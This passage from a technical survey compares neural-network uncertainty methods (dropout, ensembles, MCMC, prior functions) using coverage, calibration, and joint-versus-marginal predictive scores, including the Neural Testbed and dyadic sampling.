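For example, if G(x) = x, the noise has σ = 1 and the squared training inputs sum to 100, then V = 0.01. At x* = 5 the standard deviation is √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. Because the prior is flat, the anchor's 95% intervals contain the true function in exactly 95% of repeated experiments, so Bayesians and frequentists can both accept it as a standard.

The anchor also gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased prediction. If a network's estimated uncertainty is below this limit, either its predictions are biased or its error bars are too small for its typical error.

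The researchers compared three kinds of dropout with three kinds of ensemble, each with 120 members. In one problem, the networks learned a sum of four sine waves, which is harder to learn at higher frequencies. The researchers used 50 training points in each setting and repeated the experiment 50 times with fresh noise. As the frequency rose, every network's errors grew, but the dropout methods' error bars hardly widened, so their coverage fell far below 95%. Two ensembles did better, one with members trained on resampled data and one trained with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to raise the loss. Their coverage stayed near 95% and then rose to almost 100% at high frequencies, which means their intervals had become too wide.

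The second problem is a polynomial in several inputs, with a training set that grows ninefold with each added input. Ordinary dropout's intervals contained the true value about 80% of the time inside the training range. Outside that range, coverage was poor for all the deep learning methods, including ensembles, which had done well beyond the training data in the sine problem.

A network cannot match the anchor, because it has to learn the shape of the function, which the anchor is given. Schmähling and colleagues present the anchor as a target to approach. Comparing a method with the anchor shows how far its error bars are from the best available but, unlike a comparison with HMC, not how well it approximates a network's posterior.

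### Simulated classification with known probabilities

In classification, one label per input cannot show what the probability should have been. Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, which searched aerial images for hidden targets. They marked a pixel as decided if the 80% interval for its probability of containing a target lay entirely above 0.8 or entirely below 0.2. The share of decided pixels was 81% for a Bayesian network sampled with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), 71% for a deep ensemble and 27% for variational inference. In a scene of 1.5 million pixels, the gap between MCMC and the ensemble is 150,000 pixels, and the images could not show which method was right.

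One study simulated a problem with two inputs and two classes, in which the true class probability was known at every point. It fitted each method to 100 simulated datasets and checked how often the method's 90% intervals contained the true probability. All the networks had two hidden layers of ten units, and each ensemble method used 100 networks or passes.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width | ECE |
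|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, MCMC | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| MC dropout | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Four methods have the same expected calibration error (ECE), although their coverage ranges from 0.48 to 0.91. Errors in opposite directions cancel within ECE's bins, and ECE does not measure the uncertainty a method assigns to its own probabilities. Variational inference had the widest intervals in the table, but they still missed the truth 41% of the time, so many of them must have been in the wrong place.

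Deep ensembles did worst here and best in Staber and Da Veiga's regression study. Network size may explain much of the difference. A network with two inputs and two layers of ten units has about 150 weights, and copies trained from different random starts may well end up computing nearly the same function. Staber and Da Veiga's smallest network had 2,651 weights, and some of their problems had about 100 training points, which leaves more room for the copies to differ. Ries and colleagues offer an explanation that applies at any network size. Every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data, so the spread among members reflects only the randomness of training and leaves out the variation that would come from drawing a different training set.

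Resampling the data for each ensemble member requires no extra training and raised coverage from 0.48 to 0.84. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had dropped this step because it made their scores worse. Both findings can be right. Each resample omits some rows, which harms the predictions, but the variation between resamples improves the intervals' coverage. A held-out score mostly reflects the harm to the predictions.

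### The error that an ensemble shares

The intervals can also fail when there is enough data, if all the networks make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in a position paper, now titled *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, that the usual division of uncertainty into noise and ignorance gives wrong results in this case.

Their example is a function that runs through more than seven full waves between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is smooth after that. The noise has standard deviation x², so it is tiny on the left, where the function is hard. Regularisation, such as weight decay, keeps the mean that each ensemble member predicts too smooth to follow the waves. If the true function is f(x) and the network's mean is f̂(x), the variance that minimises the NLL is

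σ̂²(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))²

At x = 0.1 the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the predicted mean is off by 0.5 there, the network learns a standard deviation of 0.5, fifty times too large, and the standard formula counts all of it as irreducible noise. The members all smooth over the same waves, so they agree, and the estimate of ignorance stays low. Someone who used these numbers to decide where to collect more data would avoid the region where it would help most.

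The total error bar at that point is about right, so its NLL may look acceptable, but the uncertainty is wrongly divided between its epistemic and aleatoric parts. This matters little for a forecast but a great deal for any procedure that uses only the epistemic part.

Jiménez and colleagues also examine the part of the error that does vary. Let D be the training set and γ the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. The variance of a prediction splits into

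Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

The first term is the spread caused by training, averaged over datasets, and the second is the spread caused by the data. A deep ensemble estimates only the first, for the one dataset available. As a reference, they drew 20 training sets from the simulator and trained ten networks on each. The spread of these 200 networks was wider than that of a ten-member ensemble. Every other method they tested, including ensembles trained on resampled data, also gave epistemic estimates below the reference.

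A Bayesian can answer part of this criticism. The posterior describes what to believe given the observed data, which is different from variation across unobserved datasets. The two coincide for Schmähling and colleagues' anchor because its prior is flat, but not in general. Jiménez and colleagues count a strong prior as a source of bias, whereas a Bayesian sees it as a statement of knowledge. That defence works if the modeller believes the prior, but few people have real beliefs about individual network weights. It also doesn't address the smoothed waves, where the estimated epistemic uncertainty is low but the predicted function is wrong.

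Haußmann and colleagues also separate model bias from the variation due to training and to limited data. They argue that more data and better optimisation reduce both kinds of variation, but that a model unable to represent the truth stays biased even with unlimited data. They recommend checking the coverage of intervals and testing for bias directly.

Bias and the variation between training sets are both harder to measure on real data than in a simulator. Jiménez and colleagues suggest splitting a real dataset into parts and treating each as a new training set. With 10,000 rows and 20 parts, however, each network learns from only 500 rows, so the result describes the uncertainty of a network trained on 500 rows rather than 10,000. They also advise users to assess bias on held-out data and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Held-out error contains both noise and bias, though, and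 separating them takes several measurements at the same input, which benchmark tables seldom include.

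## What marginal scores cannot detect, in theory

A model can be right about every input taken alone and still be wrong about how the labels depend on each other. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband and colleagues illustrate this with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which, and heads and tails are equally likely. For either coin, the right prediction for the next flip is a 0.5 probability of heads.

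The predictions for the two coins differ once there are two flips. With the fair coin, each of the four possible results has probability 0.25. With the trick coin, the probability is 0.5 for two heads and 0.5 for two tails, and a mixed result is impossible.

Suppose someone flips the trick coin ten times. A predictor that treats the flips as independent gives every sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, so its joint NLL is 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The correct joint predictor gives a probability of 0.5 to the sequence that occurs, so its joint NLL is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If a benchmark scores each flip separately, both predictors average 0.69 nats per flip, however many flips it uses.

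The difference is a difference in learning. Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022), in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference*, use the chain rule of probability to write the joint NLL as a sum:

−ln q(y₁, …, yₙ) = −Σ ln q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the model's loss on one label given the earlier labels. For the trick coin, the correct predictor has a loss of 0.69 on the first flip and zero on the other nine, while the independent predictor has a loss of 0.69 on every flip.

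This matters when choosing between the coins. Suppose a player gets ten flips, may pick either coin each time and earns a pound per head. The best plan is to flip the trick coin first, keep flipping it if it lands heads and switch to the fair coin otherwise. This earns £7.25 on average, against £5 for flipping only the fair coin. The marginal predictions are the same for both coins, so they give no reason to try the trick coin first.

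### Joint predictions from an ensemble

A single network with fixed weights can only multiply its marginal predictions, so it always treats labels as independent. With several networks, or several samples of the weights, the joint prediction is

p(y₁, …, y_τ) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ Πₜ p(yₜ | xₜ, wₘ)

The joint probability is the average, over the M members, of each member's product of probabilities across the inputs. For example, suppose one member gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each of two inputs and another gives it 0.1 on both. Their probabilities for two yeses are 0.81 and 0.01, which average to 0.41. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each input, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, which loses the dependence between the two answers.

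The gap of 0.16 equals the variance of the members' probabilities. The members' disagreement, which counts as epistemic uncertainty for one input, therefore also makes labels depend on each other. If both members had predicted 0.5, the marginals would have been the same, but the joint probability would have been 0.25. If the members had instead swapped their predictions on the second input, the joint probability would have been 0.09.

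The same joint prediction can be updated with new data without retraining. If the first label is "yes", the probability that the second is also "yes" is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. Reweighting the two members by the probabilities they gave to the first label, 0.9 and 0.1, and averaging again gives the same result.

Each sampled set of weights must be used for all the inputs in the batch. In MC dropout, this means switching off the same units for every input, because a fresh random choice for each input would make the labels independent. Averaging over the sets can also take many samples, since a product of ten probabilities varies widely from one set to another.

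In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) generalise the approach to any network that takes a random index z along with its input. In a deep ensemble, z determines which member makes the prediction. They prove that this form can express every Bayesian neural network, so researchers can use a joint score to compare methods without deciding which are Bayesian.

### The KL loss of order τ

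*The Neural Testbed* turns this into a benchmark score. Let P* be the joint prediction of someone who knows the true probability of every label, and P̂ the model's joint prediction for the same τ inputs. The expected KL loss of order τ is

d_τ = E[Σ P*(y₁, …, y_τ) ln (P*(y₁, …, y_τ) / P̂(y₁, …, y_τ))]

The sum runs over all combinations of labels, and the expectation runs over problems, training sets and test inputs.

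Someone who knew which way the trick coin lands would give the true sequence of ten flips a probability of 1. The correct joint prediction then has a loss of 0.69 and the independent one has a loss of 6.93. The best possible loss is above zero because the first flip cannot be predicted with certainty.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) measures the loss against the exact posterior prediction instead, so the two losses become 0 and 6.24. This subtracts the same amount from every predictor's loss, so the ranking doesn't change. The average joint NLL also gives the same ranking, which is useful on real data, where nobody knows P*.

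Some 2026 papers, including *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando), use "joint distribution" differently, to mean the distribution of inputs and labels together.

### What joint accuracy guarantees

Wen and colleagues prove that a small joint loss is enough for good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the chosen action and the labels of τ inputs. If someone picks the action with the highest expected reward under P̂, then

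expected reward ≥ best achievable − √(2d_τ)

Here d_τ is the loss against the exact posterior prediction P̄, and "best achievable" means acting on P̄.

The proof is short. Pinsker's inequality says that the total difference between the two distributions, Σ|P̄ − P̂|, is at most √(2 KL). Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, replacing P̂ with P̄ can change the gap between any two actions by no more than this total. The chosen action was the best under P̂, so under P̄ it can trail the best one by no more than that. Jensen's inequality then extends the result from one batch to the average. (The published proof skips the step from P̂ back to P̄ for the chosen action, but the bound still holds.)

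Wen and colleagues call the loss universal because the guarantee covers every decision of this kind. The guarantee is loose, however. With a loss of 0.02 nats, the reward is guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the best, and with a loss of 0.5 nats or more there is no guarantee.

A small marginal loss gives no such guarantee when the reward depends on several labels. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two of four films and succeeds if the viewer likes at least one. There are two equally common types of viewer, and the service has no information about which type it is serving.

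| Film | Chance that type A likes it | Chance that type B likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Ranking by the averages selects films 3 and 4, but viewers of either type dislike both about 13% of the time. With films 1 and 2, a viewer almost always likes at least one, because each type likes one of them. Treating the averages as independent wrongly favors films 3 and 4, giving them about an 86% chance of success and films 1 and 2 a 75% chance.

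*Epistemic Neural Networks* proves that perfect marginal predictions can lead to decisions no better than random ones. A player bets on each of τ flips of the trick coin and gets the highest reward, 1, when wins and losses cancel. Betting heads on half the flips and tails on the other half guarantees this. If the flips are predicted as independent, every set of bets has the same expected reward, 1 − 1/τ, so the predictions give no reason to choose the balanced one. The loss can be small, however, because random bets on ten flips already earn 0.9 on average.

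### When predictions come one after another

Joint information can matter even if the score is purely marginal. Wen and colleagues consider a predictor that sees one example at a time and updates a stored summary θ using only the newest example. Suppose its marginal KL losses against the exact posterior prediction, added up from time t to the end, total at most ε. Then

I(future labels; θₜ) ≥ I(future labels; all data up to t) − ε

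where I is mutual information, the number of nats that one quantity reveals about another, given the inputs. The summary must therefore keep nearly everything the data revealed about the future labels jointly.

Suppose past data showed that a mint makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins. A predictor that stores just "0.5 for the next coin" will give the right probability for the first flip, but it won't have the information needed to move to 0 or 1 afterwards. The proof again uses the chain rule, by which the one-step losses add up to a joint loss. A predictor cannot do well at each later step unless the old summary and the labels since then contain enough information. The theorem matters only when storage is limited, because a predictor that keeps all its data meets the condition automatically.

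The last result covers choices that affect which data the predictor receives next. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses one of K slot machines and sees only that machine's payout. Suppose K − 1 machines are known to pay out half the time, and the remaining machine pays out either always or never. The marginal prediction for every machine is 0.5, so a player with only these predictions chooses at random and takes on the order of K tries to find the informative machine.

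Wen and colleagues show that good joint predictions prevent this. They use a version of Thompson sampling, a strategy that draws one plausible state of the world from current beliefs and takes the best action for it. At each round, their algorithm samples τ imagined payouts from every machine, draws payout rates consistent with them, and plays the machine with the highest rate. If payouts are 0 or 1, and the joint predictions for all K machines over τ plays stay within ε nats of the exact ones, the expected total shortfall after T rounds is at most

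√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

The first term is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling, and its per-round value shrinks towards zero. The term with τ appears because a finite number of imagined payouts only roughly identifies the best machine, and the term with ε comes from Pinsker's inequality, as before. The bound holds for any prior, including one in which the machines are related.

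This bound does not justify testing at order 10. With ten machines and τ = 10, its middle term is 2.24 per round, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 requires τ = 5,000. The support for order 10 comes from experiments in which such scores tracked performance on bandits.

### Why random inputs hide the dependence

Scoring ten labels together does not help if the ten inputs are unrelated. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bag of M coins. Each coin has its own unknown chance of heads, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. A test batch consists of τ draws from the bag, with one flip per draw. One predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every flip and treats all flips as independent. Its marginals are perfect, but it would never learn which coins favour heads.

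They prove that when τ is much smaller than M, this predictor's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most order τ³/M. The flips are related only if the same coin is drawn twice, which happens with probability about τ²/(2M), and the loss on any batch is at most τ ln 2. With 1,000 coins and ten draws, a repeat occurs in about 4% of batches. The exact predictor gains 0.057 nats from a repeated pair, so its average advantage is about 0.0025 nats on a joint NLL of 6.93. A benchmark would need a very large number of batches to detect this difference.

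The general reason follows from the chain rule of mutual information. For the exact posterior predictor, the loss of order τ is the sum, over the labels in the batch, of the information each label gives about the true probabilities, conditional on the training data and the earlier labels in the batch. Multiplying the marginal loss by τ gives the same sum without conditioning on the earlier labels. The two differ only if some labels in the batch are informative about others. The label of one random photograph gives very little information about the label of another, so on such data the loss of order τ is nearly τ times the marginal loss.

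The effect appears even in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Osband and colleagues found that with five or more input variables, the best possible predictor still had more than half the loss of one that always predicts a probability of 0.5, even when scored on batches of 10,000 random inputs.

In *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) had already found the same problem in regression, where marginal scores almost entirely determined joint log-likelihoods on random batches. They proposed the cross-normalised log-likelihood, which gives every model the means and variances of one reference model but keeps each model's own correlations between predictions. They score batches of strongly correlated points, and each model serves as the reference in turn.

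Wen and colleagues object that the joint log-likelihood is the score that guarantees good decisions, and that the alternative is designed for regression. They are right that the guarantee holds for whatever inputs a decision involves, but the other side is also right that the joint log-likelihood on random inputs can fail to show which models have learned the dependence.

### Two anchor points

Osband and colleagues keep the joint log-likelihood but change how the inputs are sampled. Dyadic sampling draws two anchor inputs at random, then fills a batch of ten by choosing between them with equal probability each time. Nearly every batch contains several copies of both, so a good predictor must model copies of the same anchor as related while allowing that the two anchors may not be.

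One anchor would not be enough to detect a predictor that ignores its input and assumes all the coins in the bag share a single unknown bias. If all ten flips come from one coin, this predictor scores as well as the exact one, but it would still be useless for choosing between coins. The table gives the expected joint NLL of ten flips for the three predictors, all of which have perfect marginals.

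| Predictor | Ten different coins | One coin, ten flips | Two coins, five flips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |
| All flips independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| All coins share one bias | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |

The exact predictor beats both of the others only with two coins. Its lead over the independent predictor is then 0.74 nats, nearly 300 times the lead that random draws from 1,000 coins would give.

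The argument against using three or more anchors is that pairs are enough for most problems. For example, a Gaussian process is determined by its means and pairwise covariances, so a Gaussian predictor that is correct for every pair of points is also correct for any larger set of points.

Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and warn that a predictor can score very well on it but very badly on large batches of varied inputs. Suppose three inputs have fixed but unknown labels of 0 or 1, any two of the labels are independent, and the third label is 1 exactly when the other two differ. A predictor that treats all three labels as unrelated gets a perfect score on every dyadic batch, even though any two of the labels determine the third.

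Exact copies create another loophole, which *Epistemic Neural Networks* acknowledges. Real datasets have one label per image, so every copy of an image in a batch carries the same label. Adding a rule to an ordinary network that identical images always share a label would make its joint NLL the sum of two marginal NLLs instead of ten, even though the network had learned nothing about how different images are related. To guard against this, Osband and colleagues also randomly cropped and flipped each copy, and the results were similar.

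Repeating a single label also assumes that labels contain no noise. If people would split evenly over whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, ten fresh labels would be a mixture, but the dataset supplies the same answer ten times. The score then favours a predictor that treats real ambiguity as ignorance. Osband and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that ordinary networks classify their chosen datasets accurately, which would be impossible if the labels were very noisy. A cleaner test would collect two independent labels per input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows that a model trained on such pairs can represent its ignorance through the correlation it predicts between the two labels, whereas a model trained on single labels can estimate only the total uncertainty.

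The dyadic recipe has remained in use. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) adopts it with batches of ten.

### When marginal predictions are enough

Many uses of a classifier don't need a joint prediction. In *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022) say that the right choice between joint and independent predictions depends on the application, but that independent predictions are "more commonly desired in machine learning applications". As an exception, they give the example of predicting a student's score when the teacher normalises scores across the class.

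If the total reward is a sum of separate rewards, one per input, its expected value depends only on the marginal predictions, however strongly the labels depend on each other. The theorem of Wen and colleagues also applies at order 1, so a small marginal loss guarantees good decisions about one input at a time. Kirsch and colleagues therefore recommend the marginal score for a model that stays fixed after training, and the joint score for one that has to adapt as new labels arrive.

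Even a fixed model can need joint predictions if the total loss is not the sum of the losses on individual predictions. Suppose a hospital's classifier reads 100 scans a day and has a 5% chance of misreading each one. The expected number of errors is five whether the errors are independent or all happen together. If they are independent, more than 20 errors in a day is practically impossible. If they all come from one shared mistake, there is a 5% chance that all 100 readings are wrong, and a hospital that can recheck only 20 scans a day should prepare for that.

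The argument for joint scores in sequential learning is also limited, because the joint NLL measures how well a model would update by reweighting its existing members, and many systems retrain on the new labels instead. Retraining can repair a poor joint prediction, so a system that retrains after every batch doesn't need the old model's joint prediction to learn from the new labels. It may still need that prediction to choose which labels to collect, because ten near-copies of one doubtful image would each look worth labelling if judged separately.

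## Problems scored on joint predictions

In theory, two methods can score the same on marginal predictions and very differently on joint ones. Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed in 2021 to find out whether popular methods differ in this way in practice. It generates artificial classification problems, so predictions can be scored against the true probability of every label.

### How the Neural Testbed works

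The testbed runs each method through the same steps:

1. Draw a random network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 50 rectified linear units, and one output for each of two labels.
2. Divide the outputs by a temperature of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 and convert them to probabilities. These are the true probabilities for the problem.
3. Draw 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 training inputs from a standard Gaussian, and a label for each from the true probabilities.
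4. Train the method on these examples.
5. Draw 1,000 test batches and compare the probability that the method gives to each batch's labels with their true probability.

The temperature sets the noise level. If the two outputs differ by 0.1, the more likely label has a probability of 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.01, 0.73 at 0.1 and 0.55 at 0.5. There are ten random networks for every combination of temperature and training size, so each method trains on 210 datasets. Its score is its average KL loss across these datasets.

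Hypermodels and ensembles with prior functions are less common than the other five methods. A hypermodel turns a short random vector into a full set of weights, so each new vector gives a new network. An ensemble with prior functions is a deep ensemble whose members each also contain a fixed random network. The MCMC method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Order-1 loss | Order-10 loss | Order-10 loss / order-1 loss |
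|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 | 10.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 | 10.6 |
| MC dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 | 10.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 | 10.7 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 | 7.9 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 | 7.8 |

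On marginal predictions, six of the seven methods are within 0.002 of each other, and the seventh, MCMC, is about 5% better. On joint predictions, the methods split into two groups. Adding prior functions to the deep ensemble reduces its order-10 loss by 0.34 nats, which means it assigns about 1.4 times as much probability to a typical batch of ten labels.

The last column shows how much dependence each method captures. A single network treats labels as independent, so its expected order-10 loss is exactly ten times its order-1 loss. Its measured ratio is 10.6, presumably because of sampling noise in the test batches. The deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop have almost the same ratio, so they seem to learn almost nothing about how labels depend on each other in these problems.

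The deep ensemble fails because its members hardly disagree. Osband and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries of several members and found that they were similar without prior functions but diverse when prior functions were added. The same lack of variety among small networks probably explains why deep ensembles gave narrow intervals in Ries and colleagues' simulated problem.

MCMC ranked first but needed far more computation than the other methods. It trained on 500,000 batches and averaged the predictions of 400 networks saved during training.

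### What prior functions add

Member m of an ensemble with prior functions computes

fₘ(x) = gₘ(x) + α pₘ(x)

where gₘ is trainable, pₘ is a random network that never changes, and α sets its scale. Where there are training data, gₘ learns to cancel pₘ, so the members agree. Elsewhere, nothing forces it to do so, and the members keep their different random values.

Suppose that, far from the data, the trainable parts output zero and the fixed parts output +2 in one member and −2 in another. These outputs convert to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 for label 1. The average is still 0.5, but the members now disagree, so the fixed networks have changed the joint prediction without changing the marginal one.

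In linear regression, this approach can give the exact posterior if the training labels are also randomly perturbed. Take a model y = w + noise, with a prior variance of 1 for the weight w, a noise variance of 1 and a single observed label y. The exact posterior for w has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. Each member draws a starting value w₀ from the prior and a label error ε from the noise distribution, then minimises

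(y + ε − w)² + (w − w₀)²

The solution is w = (y + ε + w₀)/2. Over many members, its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, which match the exact posterior. Without ε, the variance would be only 1/4. With neither random term, as in a plain ensemble with weight decay, every member would end up at y/2 and the ensemble would show no uncertainty about w.

Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, used the same principle on a much larger scale, drawing posterior samples for the linearised version of an image classifier with 11 million weights without storing its covariance matrix. Ordinary non-linear networks have no such guarantee, so the evidence that prior functions work has to come from experiments.

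In the two-input testbed, prior functions improved joint predictions significantly only with 30 training points or fewer. With more data, little epistemic uncertainty remains, so the right joint prediction is close to the product of the marginals. Four of the seven training sizes are 30 or below, so the averages in the table give a lot of weight to the sizes where prior functions help most.

### The selection rule and the matched generator

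Osband and colleagues chose each method's hyperparameters by a grid search that minimised

order-1 loss + (order-10 loss) / 10

The two terms are about equal for a single network, at 0.129 and 0.137. Under this rule, a setting that improves the order-10 loss by 0.1 is preferred even if it worsens the order-1 loss by almost 0.01, about 7% of a typical score. The order-1 column therefore does not show the best marginal score each method could reach. The two goals conflict for at least one related method, the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that a smaller prior scale improved its order-1 loss, but a scale that was too small or too large worsened its joint loss.

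Neither the rule nor the size of the search can explain why the popular methods did badly at order 10. The rule rewarded good performance at that order. The listed options multiply out to 1,728 combinations for Bayes by Backprop, which came last, and 24 for MCMC, which came first. The deep ensemble had 70 and the ensemble with prior functions had 150.

A more serious objection is that the ensemble with prior functions used information that nobody has in practice. Its fixed networks came from the same random process that generated the problems, and their scale depended on each problem's true temperature, from 30 at the lowest noise level to about 4 at the highest. The hypermodel's fixed part was similar to the generator but had a smaller gain and smaller layers, with ten hidden units each.

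This is defensible because a Bayesian method is supposed to start from the right prior, and the testbed measures how well it then uses the data. But a plain deep ensemble cannot incorporate such a prior, so part of the gap between the two ensembles comes from knowing the generator.

The trained networks also match the generator. Single networks, for example, have two hidden layers of 50 units, like the networks that produced the labels. Osband and colleagues suggest that this match and their selection rule may explain why no method beat a single network on calibration, contrary to much of the literature. The tie at order 1 may be a feature of small, well-specified problems, and it doesn't contradict the gains that deep ensembles showed on photographs.

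They tested how much the generator mattered by keeping the tuned methods and changing the networks that produced the data, trying seven activation functions and five widths from 5 to 100 units. Order-10 scores stayed highly correlated across these variants. Order-1 scores sometimes became negatively correlated, as expected if the methods are practically tied and noise decides their order. These results are good evidence that the exact generator doesn't matter, but because every variant was still a small random network, they are weak evidence about other kinds of data.

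### More inputs and real data

With two inputs, ten random test points are often close enough together for their labels to be related. With more inputs they rarely are, so dyadic sampling draws each batch from only two points. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), Osband and colleagues extended the testbed to 10 and 100 inputs, with training sets of 2 to 100,000 points, and scored it with both random and dyadic sampling.

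At 100 inputs, neither marginal predictions nor batches of ten random points showed significant differences between the methods. On dyadic batches, the same trained methods scored far apart and ranked in the same order as in the original two-input problems. The largest training set on which prior functions made a significant difference on dyadic batches also grew with the number of inputs. Random batches would have suggested that prior functions stop helping in higher dimensions.

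The researchers then replaced the random networks with ten public datasets. Three were tables (iris flowers, wine quality and German credit records) and seven were image collections, five of them of handwritten characters. They trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples and on the full training set, and tuned every method separately for each dataset and training size.

After tuning, no method was significantly better than the single network on marginal predictions. The differences were large on dyadic batches, and the methods that did well on the testbed also did well here. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 0.99. It remained high when the researchers used only the full training sets, and it was significant on each individual dataset except iris.

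This result partly addresses the objection about the generator, because no one can draw prior functions from the process that produces handwritten digits. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares seven methods that fell into two widely separated groups on the original testbed. If the same groups appear on real data, the correlation will be high even if the order within each group is random.

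The real-data test is also narrow. Every method used small fully connected networks, even for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where convolutional networks are much more accurate. The datasets have only one label per image, so when a dyadic batch repeats an image, the label is always the same. Methods therefore score better if they treat ambiguity in an image as a lack of knowledge.

Osband and colleagues also found that combinations of method and hyperparameters that did better on the testbed generally did better on real data, and that this pattern was clearer for joint predictions than for marginal ones. They say that tuning on the testbed for use on real data would beat choosing at random, but they don't recommend it.

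### Correlations in regression

Wang and colleagues had asked a similar question about regression a little earlier. They measured, in three ways, how accurately a model whose prediction is too low at one input can identify other inputs where its predictions are also likely to be too low.

The most direct measure, called metacorrelation, needs artificial data. Functions are drawn from a Gaussian process, for which the exact correlation between the values at any two inputs can be calculated. The metacorrelation is how closely a model's correlations follow the exact ones. A model scores well if it gets the order and spacing of the correlations right.

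The next measure is a task, transductive active learning, in which a model chooses new training points to improve its predictions at test inputs it already knows. For a Gaussian model, the information that a measurement at x gives about the function at a test input u is

−½ ln(1 − Cov(x, u)² / (σᵤ² (σₓ² + σₙ²)))

where σₓ² and σᵤ² are the model's variances at the two inputs and σₙ² is the noise variance. Suppose both variances are 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. A candidate whose correlation with the test input is 0.9 gives 0.67 nats of information, and one with a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005. Their marginal predictions could be identical, so only the correlation shows which one to measure.

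On artificial data, the models' metacorrelations had a correlation of 0.76 with their results on this task. When the models instead chose the points they were most uncertain about, a method that uses only marginal variances, the quality of their variances had no visible relation to the results.

Since the task requires repeated training, the third measure is a substitute that needs less computation, the cross-normalised log-likelihood, which a good marginal fit does not improve. The researchers scored batches of five points and ranked seven models on eight of the UCI datasets. In the next table, 0 would mean that a model always ranked first, 6 that it always ranked last, and 3 that it was average. The two active-learning columns cover seven datasets, leaving out Naval, and average over five models that made the final predictions.

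| Model | Rank, cross-normalised score | Rank, active learning (log-likelihood) | Rank, active learning (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 1.82 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Deep ensemble of 100 | 1.91 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Gaussian process | 2.02 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Functional Bayesian network | 2.28 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Noisy natural gradient | 3.88 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 4.36 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| MC dropout | 4.73 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

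The functional network has a prior over functions instead of weights, and noisy natural gradient is a variational method that allows correlated weights. HMC did best on all three measures. Dropout had the worst correlations overall despite good marginal log-likelihoods, as expected from the coin examples. But on the active-learning task, dropout beat both variational methods and came slightly ahead of the deep ensemble by RMSE. The broad grouping of methods is consistent across the two benchmarks, as Wang and colleagues say, but dropout's place in it is not.

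Ranks also don't show how small some gaps are. On Energy, the cross-normalised scores ran from −1.378 for the best model to −1.437 for the worst, with standard errors of about 0.065 across the ten runs. On Yacht the gap was large, with the deep ensemble scoring −2.00 and dropout −2.67.

The researchers tuned each model on its marginal log-likelihood, so, unlike on the Neural Testbed, tuning did not favor models that represented the dependence between predictions accurately. Despite this difference, both studies found that dropout and Bayes by Backprop represent dependence poorly and that long sampling runs represent it well.

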